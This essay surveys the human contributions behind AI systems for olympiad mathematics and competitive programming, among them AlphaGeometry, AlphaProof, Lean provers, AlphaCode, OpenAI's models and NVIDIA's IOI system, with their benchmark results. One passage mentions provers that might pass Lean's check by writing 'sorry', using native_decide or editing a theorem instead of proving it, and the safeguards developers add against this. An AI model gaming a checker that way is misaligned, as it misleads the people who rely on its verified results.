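The first AlphaGeometry was trained without human text or human-written problems. AlphaGeometry 2 is less clear, because some of its language models were first trained on public mathematics datasets. One of these models did no better on its own than a same-sized model trained from scratch, but it suggested somewhat different auxiliary points, which improved the combined system. Chervonyi and colleagues don't say how many of the 42 solutions depended on this.

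Much of the human knowledge in AlphaGeometry came from its geometry language, which Trinh and colleagues adapted from earlier geometry programs. Its construction actions include taking a triangle's centroid or the centre of its inscribed circle, which geometers had singled out long before because they proved fruitful. Trinh and colleagues think these actions explain why the program rediscovered well-known theorems from random figures. The rules of Go give no similar guidance on which positions are worth studying.

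A specialised language was also necessary in practice. The AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explains that Mathlib lacked so much of the required geometry, including inscribed circles, that many olympiad problems were impractical even to state in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore gave Problem 4 to AlphaGeometry 2.

People also wrote AlphaGeometry's deduction rules. The rules of Go only determine who has won, but these rules do much of the solving, and they were enough for 14 of the 25 problems AlphaGeometry was reported to have solved. People therefore contributed far more to the verifier than in board games, and their work could contain mistakes. Duan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 problem relies on three points lying on one line without proving that they do, so they credit it with 24 problems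 rather than 25. They suspect a programming error, and since the same engine produced the training data, some of those proofs may be wrong too.

People translated the problems by hand in both of AlphaGeometry's main tests, and translation can change a problem. One 2004 problem is to prove that a point P lies between B and C, but in the translated version, P only has to lie on the line through them. AlphaGeometry proved the translated version without using one of its conditions. Trinh and colleagues present this as a more general theorem, but note that it does not guarantee that P lies between B and C.

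Chervonyi and colleagues tried to automate translation by showing Gemini several dozen human translations as examples. It correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the extended language can express. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert problems from a contest website for their own test, fewer than 20% were converted automatically and passed a numerical check. People corrected many of the rest.

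The extended language also made it harder to draw the figures that the engine needs. The first AlphaGeometry could build each figure point by point. Some of the newer problems define a point by three or more conditions at once, and a person generally had to draw the figures for these. Chervonyi and colleagues later wrote a program that found a valid figure for 43 of the 44 problems. Once AlphaGeometry 2 had the translated problem and the figure, it needed no further human help.

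## AlphaProof, with human problems and machine-found proofs

AlphaGeometry could train on theorems from random figures because its geometry language was already biased towards interesting ones. Lean covers far more of mathematics and has no such bias. AlphaProof, which handled the subjects other than geometry in Google DeepMind's entry at the 2024 olympiad, therefore practised on problems that people had written, but it found most of its training proofs itself.

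### Pretraining and human proof steps

AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters. Google DeepMind pretrained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* lists 3 million training steps, with 4,096 passages per step. If every passage had the maximum length of 1,280 tokens, pretraining covered the full dataset about 50 times.

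Google DeepMind then fine-tuned the network on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Each example pairs a proof state, which lists what is known and what remains to be proved, with the next tactic in the library's proof. This stage lasted only 500 training steps, or about seven passes through the examples. It taught the network to write tactics that Lean accepts, which gave it some chance of completing a proof before reinforcement learning began.

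A problem from the 2020 olympiad shows what tactics can do. It gives real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and the task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first uses a Mathlib theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, to show that aᵃ bᵇ cᶜ dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls a tactic that tries to derive the goal by multiplying and adding known inequalities, and gives it a few extra facts, such as the expansion of (a − b)³. People had added the theorem to Mathlib and programmed the tactic, while AlphaProof chose them and found extra facts that worked.

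### Eighty formal statements for every problem

AlphaProof started with Mathlib's proofs, but reinforcement learning also needs statements to practise on. Google DeepMind's Gemini translator turned about one million human problems into 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), or about 80 for each problem. Google DeepMind tested the translator on 50 olympiad problems and 50 from the Putnam, a yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

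Training could still work if many of the 80 million statements were mistranslated. Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, so the reward is correct for that statement even if it doesn't match the original problem. Suppose the problem is to prove that (a/b) · b = a when b is not zero, and the translator leaves out the condition on b. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, so the translated claim fails for a = 1 and b = 0. A prover that finds this counterexample has disproved the statement and learned something true about division in Lean, although the counterexample would earn nothing in a contest.

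Mistranslation still makes training less effective. Some errors make a statement so trivial that the prover learns almost nothing from proving it, and others make it so hard that the prover wastes its attempts. If the translator regularly failed at one kind of problem, the prover would also get little practice with it.

### Proving, disproving and choosing what to practise

AlphaProof's main training stage used reinforcement learning with a tree search like AlphaZero's, with tactics in place of moves. A Go program's network can give every move a probability because there are at most 362, but a tactic is a piece of text, and the number of possible tactics is unlimited. AlphaProof's network therefore generates six tactics at a time, and can generate more at proof states the search keeps returning to.

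Proofs also branch in a way that games don't. A tactic may split a goal into cases, such as n even and n odd, and every case must be proved. *Aristotle* (2025) describes how a later prover of the same name, built by the company Harmonic, handles this. Its search picks the most promising tactic, then works on the hardest of the resulting cases, since the tactic is useless if that case can't be proved.

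AlphaProof spent half of its attempts trying to disprove statements, which allowed it to learn from false ones. A scheduler chose which statements to attempt, giving a weight of 1 to those it classed as interesting, 0.1 to undecided ones, 0.001 to fully proved ones and 0 to disproved ones. "Interesting" presumably means that the prover succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. If so, the rule serves the same purpose as AlphaStar's weighting of opponents, which favoured games whose results were hard to predict. The scheduler also started each statement with a search budget of 250 simulations and raised it by 17% after each failure, so the budget would reach its limit of 16,000 after 27 failures.

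AlphaProof trained on the proofs its search found along with human proofs from Mathlib, whose steps made up 10% of the data at this stage. If this share held in every batch of 4,096 over the million training steps, AlphaProof trained on human proof steps about 410 million times, or about 1,400 times for each of the 300,000 human proof steps. These figures are calculated from the published settings, not reported by Google DeepMind. On the same assumption, AlphaProof's own proof steps accounted for about 3.7 billion training examples, drawn from a store that held up to 60 million steps at a time.

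The settings show that AlphaProof used human proofs throughout, but it may not have needed them. In HOL Light experiments by Bansal and colleagues, adding human proofs to reinforcement learning helped only a little.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by search alone, it can keep training while it works on the problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. It generates variants of the problem, sometimes millions of them, tries to prove or disprove them, and learns from its successes. For a claim about all positive integers a and b, a variant might fix b = 1 or ask for a weaker conclusion. A hard problem gives the network no successes to learn from at first, but some variants are easy enough to prove, and a network that has learned from them has a better chance with the original.

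During this phase, a quarter of the training data came from Mathlib and the main training run. The search began with 125 simulations per attempt and doubled the number after each failure.

The supplement reports how often AlphaProof solved past olympiad problems in formal-IMO, a set of problems translated into Lean. It measures computing in TPU time, so 500 TPU-days could mean 500 of Google's TPU chips running for one day.

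| Computing per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Test-time reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Test-time reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Computing increases 360,000-fold from the first row to the last. Algebra gains 28 percentage points and number theory 37, but combinatorics gains only nine. Combinatorics problems often define their own objects, such as a game or a way of colouring a board, and a general library is unlikely to have many theorems about those.

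The table can't show how much of the improvement comes from training on variants, because the third row uses 100 times as much computing as the second. A fair test would give plain search the same 50 TPU-days. Harmonic ran this kind of comparison with Aristotle, which retrains on its own attempts at a problem and at the intermediate results it has proposed. With the same search budget, Aristotle solved difficult problems that the model had failed to solve without this extra training.

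On Putnam problems, the solve rate rose from 26.9% to 61.5% in algebra, from 40.1% to 64.3% in analysis and from 16.5% to 38.9% in linear algebra over the same range of computing. The 39.5% listed for Putnam geometry at 12 TPU-hours looks wrong, because the rate then falls to 30.0% at 50 TPU-days. It may be a copying error, since the figure for number theory at 12 TPU-hours is also 39.5%.

These were old problems, and the pretraining text may have included their solutions. The 2024 olympiad removed that doubt.

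### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Myers and Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, gave each solution the full seven points. The score was at the top of the silver range, one point below gold.

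AlphaProof solved three problems, including the contest's hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. But contestants had nine hours for the whole exam, while Google DeepMind reports that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others.

People also translated all six problems into Lean by hand. Four of the six required an answer as well as a proof. Problem 2, for instance, was to find all pairs of positive integers with a certain property. Lean can check only a definite claim, such as that (1, 1) is the only such pair, so a person or program has to propose the answer first. Google DeepMind used Gemini 1.5 Pro for this, giving it a collection of hand-written examples and the ability to run Python programs. It generated hundreds of candidate answers, according to a passage from the AlphaProof paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*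 (Wieser, 2025), a forum thread started by one of the paper's authors. The candidates included the correct answer for all four problems. AlphaProof then had to disprove the wrong candidates and prove the right one, and it succeeded on three of the four.

AlphaProof did not go beyond human level. Fifty-eight contestants won gold, so at least 58 school pupils scored higher than the two systems combined, in nine hours and without anyone translating the problems into Lean. AlphaProof contributed 21 points to the combined score. It solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved, but they did so far faster. Matching people at a task that few can do was still remarkable for a machine, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes the result as the first medal-level performance by an AI system.

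### What AlphaProof took from people

| Human input | What AlphaProof used |
|---|---|
| What the starting model learned from people | 300 billion tokens of pretraining and 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib |
| The training problems | About one million problems in ordinary mathematical language |
| The translation into checkable form | A fine-tuned Gemini model in training, people at the olympiad |
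| The verifier | Lean's proof checker, with the definitions, theorems and tactics of Mathlib |
| Help at test time | Hand-written examples for guessing the answers |

AlphaProof learned from its own results, as AlphaZero did, but it used all five inputs, far more than AlphaZero. Reinforcement learning reduced its need for human proofs, which are scarce in Lean, but it still needed human problems. The machine translator turned those problems into 80 times as many, all still based on problems that people had thought up.

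The verifier also needs continuing human work. In the forum thread, a reader pasted one of AlphaProof's published proofs into Lean and got an error. Another reader attributed the error to a change Lean's developers had since made to one of the tactics. The proof remains valid in the version Google DeepMind used, but a proof that relies on a library of tactics is valid only with a particular version of that library.

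### Lean provers in 2025 and 2026

Other groups used a similar recipe with more public data. For *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) began with 928,000 problems, mostly from Numina, a public collection of exam, contest and synthetic questions. They trained two models to translate the problems into Lean in different styles, and kept a translation only if Lean could read it and a language model judged that it matched the original. This produced 1.64 million formal statements, to which they added 140,000 from an existing set.

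An earlier prover wrote 16 candidate proofs for every statement. Lin and colleagues trained a new prover on the proofs that Lean accepted, used it to find more, and repeated this for eight rounds. They ended with proofs of more than 800,000 of their own statements. The final prover solved 57.6% of miniF2F, a set of school and olympiad problems, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 7 of the 644 problems in PutnamBench, which contains Putnam problems since 1962, which was enough to rank first on the public leaderboard in early 2025.

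ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports solving 580 of the 660 problems in a later version of PutnamBench. Its training statements came from public datasets and from mathematics textbooks that ByteDance had translated into Lean, including volumes of the Graduate Texts in Mathematics series. Before reinforcement learning, ByteDance dropped statements that the model could already prove reliably and those it could never prove. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on the remaining statements rose from about 50% to nearly 90%.

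The prover trained in this way solved 359 of the 660 problems alone. The full system solved another 221 by first writing a proof in ordinary language. A second model turns that proof into a Lean outline made up of smaller claims, and the prover tries to prove each one. The system breaks down any claim that is too hard and revises the outline if a claim is false. ByteDance trained the outlining model partly on a language model's judgments, but Lean still checks the final proof.

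Harmonic's Aristotle works similarly to AlphaProof and uses a model with more than 200 billion parameters. As with AlphaProof, people translated the problems and a language model suggested the answers. In 2025 Aristotle produced Lean proofs for four of the six olympiad problems and a separate, machine-checked proof for the geometry problem, which was enough for gold. Seed-Prover 1.5 also solved five of the six, although one took 16.5 hours.

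While writing the formal Lean proof for one of its solutions, Aristotle fixed an error in its informal draft. The draft treated a sequence that goes down at one point as if it went down at every step. A person could easily miss this because the draft called both kinds of sequence "decreasing", but Lean would not have accepted the argument.

Axiom Math's AxiomProver attempted the December 2025 Putnam exam live. According to the company's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official proctor sent the problems after each part of the exam had begun. AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 before the exam ended. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, also from Axiom Math, reports that it solved the other four over the following days, so only eight would count under exam rules. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the same problems within nine hours.

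Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes the newest of these provers and one of the cheapest, a free model that activates only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time. In one of its two training environments, the model must prove or disprove a statement and can revise its attempt after each error message from Lean. It solves all of miniF2F. On PutnamBench, it solved 44 problems with a limit of 50,000 tokens per attempt and 587 with a limit of 4 million. The highest PutnamBench score among these provers is 637 of 672, which Logical Intelligence claims for its *Aleph prover* as of December 2025.

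| Prover | PutnamBench problems solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover | 7 of 644 | 512 attempts |
| AlphaProof | 56.1% | 500 TPU-days |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | About $4 |
| Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 | $54 to $68 |

The developers reported these scores themselves, and the dollar costs come from Mistral AI. The rows are only roughly comparable. The AlphaProof score that ByteDance quotes is probably for the set that the AlphaProof supplement calls putnam-test, which may contain different problems. Mistral AI says that Leanstral beats Seed-Prover 1.5 by seven problems, but Leanstral solved a slightly smaller share of the problems it attempted, 87.4% against 87.9%. None of this affects the main trend, a rise in the best published score from about 1% to about 95% within a year.

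Open problems are a better test of superhuman ability than old contest problems solved without a time limit. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026) reports that AxiomProver received a number-theory problem in ordinary language, without the answer. It worked out the required formula, wrote the formal statement and proved it. AlphaProof had needed people to write the formal statement and a separate model to supply the answer. Harvey (2026), in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*, reports that AxiomProver also proved Fel's conjecture, an open problem in the research literature, from a similar description. In both cases AxiomProver did something no person had done before, but that alone doesn't show how hard people had tried.

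Long research proofs have been harder for some of these systems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) gave Aristotle two research papers and asked it to turn their results into Lean. After 40 hours on the first, Aristotle had written 751 lines but left gaps at the two deepest parts of the argument. After 24 hours on the second, it had only stated the theorem. LeanMarathon's system completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. The developers of LeanMarathon's system made this comparison themselves. The proofs also already existed in ordinary language, so the test measures translation more than discovery.

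### When the formal statement is wrong

As provers improve, errors in the formal statements matter more. Lin and colleagues first counted eight solved problems on PutnamBench, but after talking to its maintainers they dropped one because its formal statement did not match the original problem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports "significant formalization issues" in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, and gives its 48% score there only for reference.

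ByteDance also tried its prover on open problems from a well-known list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, after removing some whose formal versions were wrong. The system proved 15 that ByteDance counts as correctly stated and describes as relatively simple. It proved trivial versions of others because their statements contained further errors.

A prover is especially likely to succeed on statements that a mistranslation has made trivial. Suppose a set contains 1,000 hard problems, 20 of which have become trivial in this way. A prover that can solve 1% of the correct statements will solve about 10 of those and all 20 of the faulty ones, so two thirds of its apparent successes are worthless. This share grows as the real problems get harder. The formal statement therefore needs the closest reading when a machine is claimed to have solved a famous open problem. Errors can also make a statement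 false, and then even a perfect prover can't score 100%.

Some errors are hard to notice because Lean assigns a value to expressions that mathematicians leave undefined. Besides division by zero, these include the square root of a negative number and the sum of a series that doesn't converge, both of which Lean sets to 0. The formal version of a Putnam problem from 2000 narrowly avoids such an error. The problem concerns sequences of positive numbers whose sum is A, where A is greater than 0. The formal version doesn't require the series to converge, but it is still correct because Lean gives every divergent series the sum 0, which can't equal A. AlphaProof's proof begins with this observation. If the translator had also allowed A = 0, the sequence 1, 1, 1, … would have met the condition.

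Trying to disprove a statement catches some of these mistakes. Harmonic ran Aristotle on several chapters of a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao and found counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written. Disproof can't catch an error that leaves the statement true but too easy. To catch those errors, developers rely on a language model's judgment or on a person who reads the statement.

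Statements about software raise the same difficulty. Mistral AI had Leanstral guess what properties the code in 57 software projects should have, then try to prove them. It flagged 47 properties as violated, but only 11 of these pointed to real bugs. The programmers had probably never intended many of the other 36.

Developers also have to block ways of passing Lean's check without a full proof. Lean lets an author write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, so Harmonic accepts only proofs without it. In its Putnam proofs, ByteDance avoided native_decide, a command it considers unsafe. Leanstral can edit whole files and might change a theorem instead of proving it, so Mistral AI runs a separate program that checks the result against a list of the intended theorems.

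When AxiomProver writes both the statement and the proof, a mathematician can read only the statement, which is usually far shorter. But the statement depends on definitions, and machines have begun to write those too. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's programs have translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. Nobody is likely to read all of it. A wrong definition in such a library would affect every theorem that uses it, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

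## Competition programming, with human problems and human tests

AlphaProof could attempt an olympiad problem only after people had translated it into Lean. Programming contests don't require this step, because contestants read the problem in ordinary language and submit a program, which a server runs on hidden test inputs. Between 2022 and 2026, AI systems rose from the middle of the field in online contests to first place against some of the world's best competitors. Program tests are a weaker verifier than Lean, and these systems relied on problems, tests and programs that people had written over decades.

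### How wrong programs pass

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaCode, DeepMind's first system to do about as well as an average human contestant. One example problem, Backspace, gives two strings, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter, but may press backspace instead of any letter, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program has to determine whether this can produce t.

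A careless programmer might write a program that checks only whether the letters of t occur in s in the right order. This program gets three of the problem's four examples right but fails on s = ababa and t = bb. Both b's occur in s, but pressing backspace instead of typing the a between them deletes the first b. If the tests left out this case, the wrong program would pass.

Contest organisers write many hidden tests to catch such mistakes, but researchers who build training sets from old contests often get only some of them. Codeforces, a large contest website, doesn't show long tests in full, and those are often the ones that expose slow programs. To measure the effect of missing tests, Li and colleagues took from each of several collections 50 problems that a language model had apparently solved, and examined one accepted program for each problem. The collections included APPS and HumanEval,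 two older public collections, and their own CodeContests.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | No time limits for most problems |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, with added tests | 204 | 4% | 46% |

Li and colleagues made the added tests by changing existing inputs slightly, for example by increasing a number by one or swapping letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct human programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems that had too few tests or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program that always prints "YES" could pass those. The 4% figure comes from two programs out of 50, so the true rate could be above 10%. Nearly half of the accepted programs were still wrong or too slow, and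 speed is much of what these contests test.

The false-positive rate also depends on how many programs the model tries. Suppose one program in 100,000 is correct, and one in 10,000 is wrong but passes a weak set of tests. Among a million programs, about 10 correct ones and 100 wrong ones would pass, so reinforcement learning against those tests would mostly reward wrong programs.

Good tests are still scarce. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected 22,000 problems from contests and programming websites. The company checked that known correct programs passed the tests and known wrong ones failed, and ran programs from a language model to find further faults. Only about 4,000 problems had tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning, and the company dropped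 almost 800 of these because their tests took more than five minutes to run.

In an official contest, the organisers run their own hidden tests on everyone's programs, so weak tests in a training set don't inflate a system's results.

### AlphaCode's million programs

AlphaCode learned mainly by imitation. Li and colleagues pretrained it on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, then fine-tuned it on 13,328 problems and about 12 million programs people had submitted as solutions, roughly a third of them correct. The fine-tuning borrowed a technique from reinforcement learning, but it never used rewards from running AlphaCode's own programs.

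For each new problem, AlphaCode generated up to a million programs but could submit only ten. It first discarded the roughly 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement. A second model then generated more inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on them. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs produce the same outputs and incorrect ones vary.

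In ten Codeforces contests, AlphaCode's average rank was within the top 54.3%. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1238, which placed it within the top 28% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The largest model solved only about four to seven percentage points more of the problems each time it wrote ten times as many programs.

A smaller version, writing 100,000 programs per problem, solved 21.5% of problems when pretrained on human code from GitHub and 10.5% without pretraining. The version without pretraining still learned from the human solutions, so the experiment doesn't show what a model could do with tests alone.

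### o1-ioi and o3 at the 2024 informatics olympiad

OpenAI moved from imitation to reinforcement learning with o1, a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It can also run its code and correct mistakes before giving a final program. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares several models on simulated Codeforces contests held after their training data ended:

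| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training in long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with more reinforcement learning on programming | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, with its full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, an early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils. The olympiad has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem consists of subtasks, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn points on smaller ones. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

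The selection strategy resembled AlphaCode's.

1. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It wrote generators for random test inputs and checkers that decide whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. It kept 256 inputs that at least three quarters of the checkers accepted.
3. It grouped programs with identical outputs and ranked the groups, using a learned grader, the new inputs and the public examples. OpenAI had tuned the weights of these scores on earlier olympiads.
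4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks, and moved on when a subtask had full marks.

o1-ioi competed under the same time and submission limits as the pupils and scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. Submitting fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156 points, so the selection strategy added 57. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection strategy, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360.

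o1-ioi had therefore written programs worth a gold medal but could not pick them out. With 10,000 submissions, the official tests did the picking, which makes 362.14 in effect a pass@k score for a very large k. It measures what the model can produce, and 213 measures what it could have won.

OpenAI later ran o3 on the same six problems. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem from the full problem statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These submissions scored 395.64, which was above the gold threshold, and stayed within the normal submission limit. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. It often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

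OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning can replace strategies designed by people. The scores support a narrower conclusion, that a stronger model needs such strategies less. The version of o3 tested had newer training data than o1-ioi as well as more reinforcement learning. A fair test would run o3 with o1-ioi's selection strategy and o1-ioi with o3's simple rule, but OpenAI doesn't report either result.

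o3's Codeforces rating also depended on a learned grader, which ranked 1,162 programs for each problem before o3 submitted up to ten of them. On one problem, only six of the programs were correct, so ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time. o3's first submission was correct. Because the grader was learned rather than hand-written, using it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, but o3 would have done much worse if it had written only one program per problem. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active competitors, though the best people still solved more problems.

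### Contest results in 2025 and 2026

An OpenAI system placed sixth against 330 human contestants at the 2025 informatics olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) cites an OpenAI researcher for this ranking. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the same olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their method, GenCluster, also generated many programs and grouped them by behaviour. They note that companies claiming gold medals have often not disclosed their methods.

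At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. In 2025 OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Since no score above 12 was possible, the one-problem lead may understate how far ahead OpenAI's system was. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems after starting ten minutes late (quoted in Willison, 2025).

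According to an OpenAI researcher whom Willison also quotes, OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental model to solve the problems, and the experimental model chose which answers to submit. The first submission was correct for 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes, but the ICPC uses penalties only to break ties between teams that solve the same number of problems.

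AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, also holds optimisation contests, which it calls heuristic. Contestants get one open-ended task with no known best answer, such as planning short delivery routes. Better answers earn more points, so even strong contestants have room to improve. In the 2025 final, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, scored about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion for OpenAI's model, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). He won by about 9.5%, but that margin depends on how the organisers scored the task, so it isn't a general measure of skill.

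Sakana AI's ALE-Agent also improved at these tasks. *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025) reports that it placed 21st among more than 1,000 people in a regular AtCoder contest in May 2025. Sakana AI says the agent later won another contest against 804 people, using several companies' models and $1,300 of computing.

The organisers of the 2026 AtCoder final chose an optimisation task meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system won easily. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match its score. He stressed that this was hard to predict, but working time is a more useful measure of the gap than a percentage of points.

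OpenAI's system also won the 2026 algorithm final, in which programs must compute exact answers. It solved all five problems, for the maximum of 8,300 points, and the runner-up solved three, for 4,300. None of the 12 human finalists solved the other two. This is stronger evidence of superhuman performance than an olympiad result because the finalists were among the best competitors of any age. The system needed about three hours for its fourth problem and longer for the fifth, although it had usually solved everything within an hour in OpenAI's tests on earlier contests.

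At the 2026 informatics olympiad, NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 of 600 points. The best of nearly 400 contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system outscored the olympiad's top contestant. They ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public.

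The conditions differed considerably:

| Contest | Models | Attempts | Hardware | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC 2025, OpenAI | GPT-5 and an experimental model | 20 submissions for 12 problems | Not disclosed | Official ICPC judge |
| AtCoder optimisation final 2025, OpenAI | Not disclosed | Five minutes between submissions | Not disclosed | Contest sponsored by OpenAI |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026, OpenAI | A model comparable to GPT-5.6 | Number of programs not disclosed | Not disclosed | Exhibition match at a contest sponsored by OpenAI |
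| IOI 2026, NVIDIA | One model with 550 billion parameters | Up to 1,800 programs and 50 submissions per problem | Up to 760 GB300 processors | None |

AtCoder's server scored the programs automatically, so the sponsorship doesn't suggest that OpenAI influenced the judging. NVIDIA's result warrants more caution because the olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the official rankings.

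### How NVIDIA's system worked

NVIDIA's system worked in five rounds. In each of the first four, it wrote up to 200 programs per problem and submitted ten that differed as much as possible. The server returned a score for every subtask. In the next round, the model received those scores and three earlier programs and tried to fix the remaining failures. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and submitted the ten that did best.

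With feedback from the server, an earlier version of the system raised its average score on the 2025 olympiad from 343.9 points after one round to 502.0 after five. People get the same feedback, but they can't write 200 new programs in response. The system could write so many partly because Ficek and colleagues stored the model's parameters with less precision. In tests, this made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its average score with one answer per problem from 59.4% to 52.8%.

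Ficek and colleagues describe the contest as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. After the contest, they ran a version without the enlarged last round five times. It averaged 521.72 points, but its lowest score was 495.0, slightly below Xu's. The system is therefore likely but not certain to beat the best contestant on these problems, and one olympiad can't show how it would do on others.

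Reinforcement learning contributed less to this result than one might expect from the OpenAI models. The competition model started from a version already trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but NVIDIA then prepared it for programming contests only by imitation, using reasoning and programs written by GLM-5.2, another company's language model. Further reinforcement learning on a model of this size would have exceeded NVIDIA's computing budget.

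For a smaller model, Ficek and colleagues measured each step on the 2025 olympiad:

| Stage | Points of 600 |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer per problem | 130 |
| After imitating a stronger model | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 291 |
| With five rounds of submissions and feedback | 468 |

Imitation added 150 points and reinforcement learning added 11. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the starting model raised its score only from 21.7% to 24.9% of the maximum in 30 training steps. Ficek and colleagues suspect that the reward carried too little information. An answer could be up to 255,000 tokens long but earned only a single 1 or 0 at the end, and the model was trained with GRPO, which uses only groups of answers with mixed results. The training was also short and used only 2,847 problems, so the experiment doesn't show the limit of what reinforcement learning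 can do, and OpenAI's much larger effort apparently gained far more from it.

### Human contributions to the programming systems

| Human input | AlphaCode | NVIDIA's 2026 system | OpenAI's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the starting model learned from people | 715 gigabytes of public code | A general language model, then imitation of GLM-5.2 | General language models, with undisclosed training data |
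| The training problems | 13,328, with human solutions | Drawn from a collection of 22,000 | Number and sources not disclosed |
| The translation into checkable form | Tests by problem setters | Tests by problem setters | Tests by problem setters at the contests |
| The verifier | Human tests, plus variants checked with human programs | Human tests, used to check the training problems and score submissions | Training tests not disclosed |
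| Help at test time | Hand-designed filtering and grouping | Hand-designed rounds and selection | Hand-designed for o1-ioi, a "small harness" at AtCoder in 2026 |

In programming, the third and fourth inputs are almost the same. A set of tests is a checkable version of the problem, and the problem setters already write the tests for the human contestants. That is why OpenAI's system could start from the same PDF as the ICPC teams, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports.

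As with AlphaProof, reinforcement learning can replace human solutions but not human problems. NVIDIA's collection covers two decades of contests but is tiny compared with AlphaProof's million problems. Machines can help enlarge such collections. Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets its own coding tasks, is designed to do without them, but the model it starts from was trained on code written by people.

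OpenAI says it didn't train any model specifically for the ICPC, but this doesn't rule out general training on old contest problems. For o1-ioi, OpenAI says only that the extra training emphasised "challenging programming problems". It hasn't disclosed how many old contest problems its later models trained on, so outsiders can't tell how much the victories of 2025 and 2026 depended on such training.

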